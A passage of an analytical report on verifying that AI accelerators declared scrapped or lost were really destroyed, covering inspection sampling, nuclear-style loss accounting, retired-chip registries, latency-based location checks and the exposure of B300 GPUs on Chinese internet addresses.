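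Sixty checks are too few when few of the declared losses are false. If 50 of 10,000 are false, 60 checks find one only 26% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding one takes about 580 checks. For a given number of false units, the chance of finding one depends on the share of the list that the inspector checks. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), a paper on auditing data, shows that checking 10% of a list catches at least one of 50 bad items more than 99% of the time, but catches a single bad item only 10% of the time.

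False scrap is harder to find than some other violations because it can involve far fewer chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) works out how many chips an inspector must sample to detect a forbidden AI training run. If the run used 1,000 chips out of 100,000, and each of them held evidence of it, sampling about 300 would give a 95% chance of detecting it. For the same chance of finding at least one of 50 false declarations among 100,000, an inspector would have to check about 5,800.

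Sampling may save too little to be worthwhile for complete accelerators. At the illustrative cost of $260 per module at a central destruction plant, checking all 1,000 modules would cost $260,000, less than 1% of the $30 million price of 1,000 working accelerators at $30,000 each. Sampling makes more sense for rejected dies and memory stacks, which are cheaper and far more numerous.

It can also work very well there. In the earlier example of the 1% rule for HBM, a plant had lost 2,900 stacks, 900 of them to diversion. An inspector who asked to see nine of the missing stacks, chosen at random from a numbered list, would have a better than 95% chance of picking at least one that the plant couldn't produce.

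### What the formula assumes

The inspector has to choose which chips to check. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests that inspectors name chips by their unique identifiers and that operators then provide access to them at short notice and at random times. An operator who distrusts the inspector may want proof that the selection was fair, and cryptographic methods can produce a random choice that neither side controls alone.

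The site also has to finalize its list before the inspector draws a sample, and keep every listed unit until afterwards. Otherwise it could claim that a chosen module had already been shredded. A sensible rule would count any unit the site can't produce as a false declaration. Storage shouldn't be a serious obstacle, since 1,000 modules at 2 kilograms each weigh two tonnes and fit in a locked cage.

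A busy repair centre may not want to wait for a batch of 1,000. It could instead hold each unit for a day while a random draw decides, with a fixed probability *p*, whether an inspector will examine it. The chance of catching at least one of *k* false units is then

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

At *p* = 6%, the chance of catching at least one of 50 is about 95%, nearly the same as with 60 checks in a batch of 1,000.

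The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the check always recognizes a false unit. The IAEA separates the probability of selecting a falsified item from the probability of identifying it. Suppose the inspector recognizes only half of the false units checked, each independently of the others. With 50 false units, the chance that 60 checks catch at least one falls from 96% to 79%, and a 95% chance takes about 115 checks. With 10 false units, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance rises from about 260 to almost 520. With four, even checking all 1,000 units gives only a 94% chance.

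Assuming that the checks are independent is optimistic. If a forger has found a dummy that always passes, all 50 will pass and a larger sample won't help. The IAEA deals with a related problem by splitting its sample among several methods. A quick method detects containers with most of their material missing, and slower ones detect smaller shortfalls. For accelerators, an inspector might weigh and photograph 200 modules, X-ray 60 of them for missing memory, and send ten to a laboratory.

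### When is a loss rate suspicious?

The unexplained difference has a counterpart in nuclear accounting called *material unaccounted for* (MUF). The IAEA calculates it for one area over one period:

$$\text{MUF} = (PB + X - Y) - PE$$

*PB* is the stock staff physically counted at the start, *X* is everything that came in, *Y* is everything that went out, and *PE* is the stock they counted at the end. The balance for chips uses the same equation but splits *Y* into units passed on and declared exits.

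A plant that handles uranium powder expects some material unaccounted for (MUF) because scales and samples are imprecise. The expected uncertainty is 0.3% at a uranium fuel factory, 4% for scrap storage and 25% for waste storage. But where operators count whole items, MUF should be zero, and the IAEA investigates any other result. Accelerators, dies and memory stacks can also be counted, so there should be no permanent allowance for unexplained differences in their numbers.

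A *tolerance*, the number of losses that a regulator accepts before asking questions, is therefore more useful for declared exits. Nuclear inspectors call discards, transfers to waste and similar bookings "MUF tuners", because an operator can use unverified ones to bring MUF to any value and so hide a theft. A false scrap record can hide the theft of an accelerator in the same way.

Suppose an operator runs 120,000 accelerators and has genuine losses of 1% a year, or 100 a month. The regulator asks questions only if declared losses exceed 1.5% a year, or 150 a month. A manager reports ten extra losses every month and sells the working units. The site declares 110 losses a month, which is under the limit, and the manager gets 120 accelerators a year, enough for 15 servers. Because the limit resets each month, the manager could divert as many as 50 a month, or 3,000 in five years, without exceeding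 it.

Comparing each month with the site's own history doesn't help much either. If failures are independent, a monthly count that averages 100 has a standard deviation of about ten (roughly the square root of the count), so 110 is an ordinary month.

A regulator could add up declared losses above the expected number from month to month, as the IAEA does with its running total, called *cumulative MUF*. This makes theft easier to detect, because the number of stolen units grows in proportion to time while chance variation grows only with its square root. The table sets the alarm at three standard deviations, one of the thresholds the IAEA commonly uses.

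| Months | Extra losses so far | Standard deviation of the total | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 17 | 52 |
| 6 | 60 | 24 | 73 |
| 9 | 90 | 30 | 90 |
| 12 | 120 | 35 | 104 |
| 24 | 240 | 49 | 147 |

On average, the running total reaches the alarm level in the ninth month. Chance can make this earlier or later, but the total is very unlikely to still be below that level after two years. By then the thief would have 240 accelerators, so the running total limits diversion but does not prevent it.

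The method depends on an accurate expected number. If the site's honest rate is really 1.05%, its losses will exceed the expected number by five units a month without any theft and trigger the alarm after about three years. If a thief was already at work when the regulator measured the "normal" rate, the expected number already includes the stolen units, so the total will never drift.

The regulator can check the baseline by comparing similar sites. Suppose ten data centres each run 12,000 accelerators of the same model, and nine of them declare about 120 losses a year. If the tenth declares 180, its count is more than five standard deviations above the rest. Poor cooling or a bad production batch could explain the excess, so it isn't proof of diversion, but it is a good reason to check more of that site's boxes. For a new product with no history, comparison with other sites may be the only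 check available.

A thief could also take a few units from each of many sites, keeping each site's total low. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a cheater will normally use the route least likely to expose them, but notes that this reasoning ignores small violations spread over several routes. Regulators could reduce this problem by also keeping totals for each recycler and repair contractor, since a scheme spread over 20 data centres may still depend on one recycler.

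### Checking a list of retired chips

If an inspector misses a false declaration, a working chip remains and may be detected later. Apple found its resold phones when they connected to mobile networks. A similar check for accelerators would need a list of the hardware identifiers of all units declared destroyed, which the maker or a regulator would consult whenever a chip turned up.

| Where the check happens | What it could catch | How to avoid it |
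|---|---|---|
| Driver download | A retired unit whose owner has to submit its identifier to get software | Copy the driver from another machine |
| Attestation | A retired unit that proves its identity with its secret key | Never request attestation |
| Repair | A retired unit sent to an authorized repair centre | Use an independent workshop |
| Resale | A retired unit offered to a buyer who looks it up | Sell to someone who doesn't care |

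Attestation gives the best evidence, but checks at resale could catch the most units in countries where the trade is legal. A buyer in Texas about to pay thousands of dollars for a used accelerator has reason to ask whether its maker will support it. Repair checks would miss much of the Chinese market because independent workshops already repair smuggled chips there.

People should be able to check only one identifier at a time and see whether it is "retired" or "not retired", since publishing the whole list would expose companies' failure rates. When a refurbished module comes off the list, the correction should name the repair centre and the unit's earlier owner. Otherwise, a corrupt employee could take a stolen chip off the list to make it look legitimate.

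Nvidia has built some of the necessary software. According to PC Gamer, Nvidia describes it as a program that customers install themselves to monitor the health, integrity and inventory of their GPUs. The program starts with the Blackwell generation, which has better attestation features than older chips. A smuggler could choose not to install it, and buyers in China have a further reason to refuse. Shilov reports in Tom's Hardware that China's main cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that such functions could serve as back doors for the US government. Nvidia denies that its hardware has back doors.

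Later checks are most useful when the original sample was small. Suppose 10 of 1,000 declared losses are false and the inspector checks 60, which gives a 46% chance of finding one. If each chip that gets away also has a 10% chance of turning up on the list at some point in its life, the overall chance is

$$1 - (0.94 \times 0.90)^{10} \approx 81\%$$

The 10% is an assumption, and nobody has measured it. A hit comes after the chip has been sold, so investigators may not recover it. But they would learn which site signed the false declaration and could then examine everything else that site had written off.

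### What a location check can prove

Location checks rely on the delay in a chip's reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after *t* milliseconds came from no farther than

$$d = 150\,t \text{ kilometres}$$

Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds to reach a Singapore server. A chip that replies in 10 milliseconds can't be in Shenzhen. A slow reply is much harder to interpret, because congested networks and indirect cables also cause delays.

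When a unit on the retired list answers, the distance helps investigators decide which country's authorities to call.

### The 32 B300s on Chinese addresses

In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava showed that outsiders can sometimes find chips without the owner's cooperation. Many data centres run Nvidia's DCGM Exporter, a tool that reports each GPU's exact model, unique identifier, temperature, workload and errors. Operators are supposed to keep it on an internal network, but Lava found more than 2,000 servers that exposed it to the internet without a password.

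Lava's four scans between March and May found more than 12,000 GPUs belonging to nearly 300 organizations, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026). On October 22, Lava reported 4,724 GPUs on internet addresses that appeared to be in China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). They included 374 Blackwell chips, including 32 B300s, which US rules restrict. About 86% of the Blackwells were in groups of eight, as in an AI server, so the B300s may have filled four servers.

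Two weeks earlier, Help Net Security had given a lower figure for China, 1,967. Neither article explains the difference, so the exact Chinese total is uncertain.

The Information made the connection to China Telecom, a state-owned carrier that Lava's post doesn't name. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* refers to chips in China Telecom's "server racks". The evidence doesn't show that the chips were in its racks, because carriers also provide addresses to their customers. Lava warned that a proxy could make hardware elsewhere appear to be in China, and that its finding "does not establish that any export-control violation occurred". Nvidia didn't deny the finding but told Tom's Hardware that smuggling was "a nonfactor".

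Nothing published suggests that the 32 B300s had been recorded as scrap or returns. But Nvidia could compare the identifiers that Lava collected with its own scrap and return records, and a match would be the first public evidence of this channel. The identifiers come from software, so Nvidia would still need attestation or a physical inspection to rule out a fake.

The method will probably find fewer chips in future, because Lava advised operators to restrict access to the tool and anyone with smuggled chips now has a good reason to do so. Even in 2026, the scans detected only 374 Blackwells, fewer than one in a thousand of the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled.

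### Machines kept offline

An accelerator can train and run AI models without an internet connection. Its owner can install drivers from a disk, keep the old firmware and let researchers work over a private network. None of the online checks would then reach it. The main drawback of staying offline is losing outside customers, which matters to a company that rents out computing but much less to a laboratory or a military institute.

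Inspectors could detect large numbers of hidden chips from their power use, without relying on the chips' connection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes "power accounting", in which inspectors compare the electricity a data centre uses with what its declared chips should need. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 10,000 hidden accelerators would add more than 12 megawatts. Normal changes in workload would hide fifty, which would add about 60 kilowatts, or 0.3% of the load in a 20-megawatt data centre.

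*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* also recommends using tips and giving inspectors wide powers to interview staff. A technician who installs a server knows it exists even if it never goes online, and may recognize a serial number that the company reported as destroyed. But inspectors can interview that technician or read the site's electricity meter only if the country lets them in.
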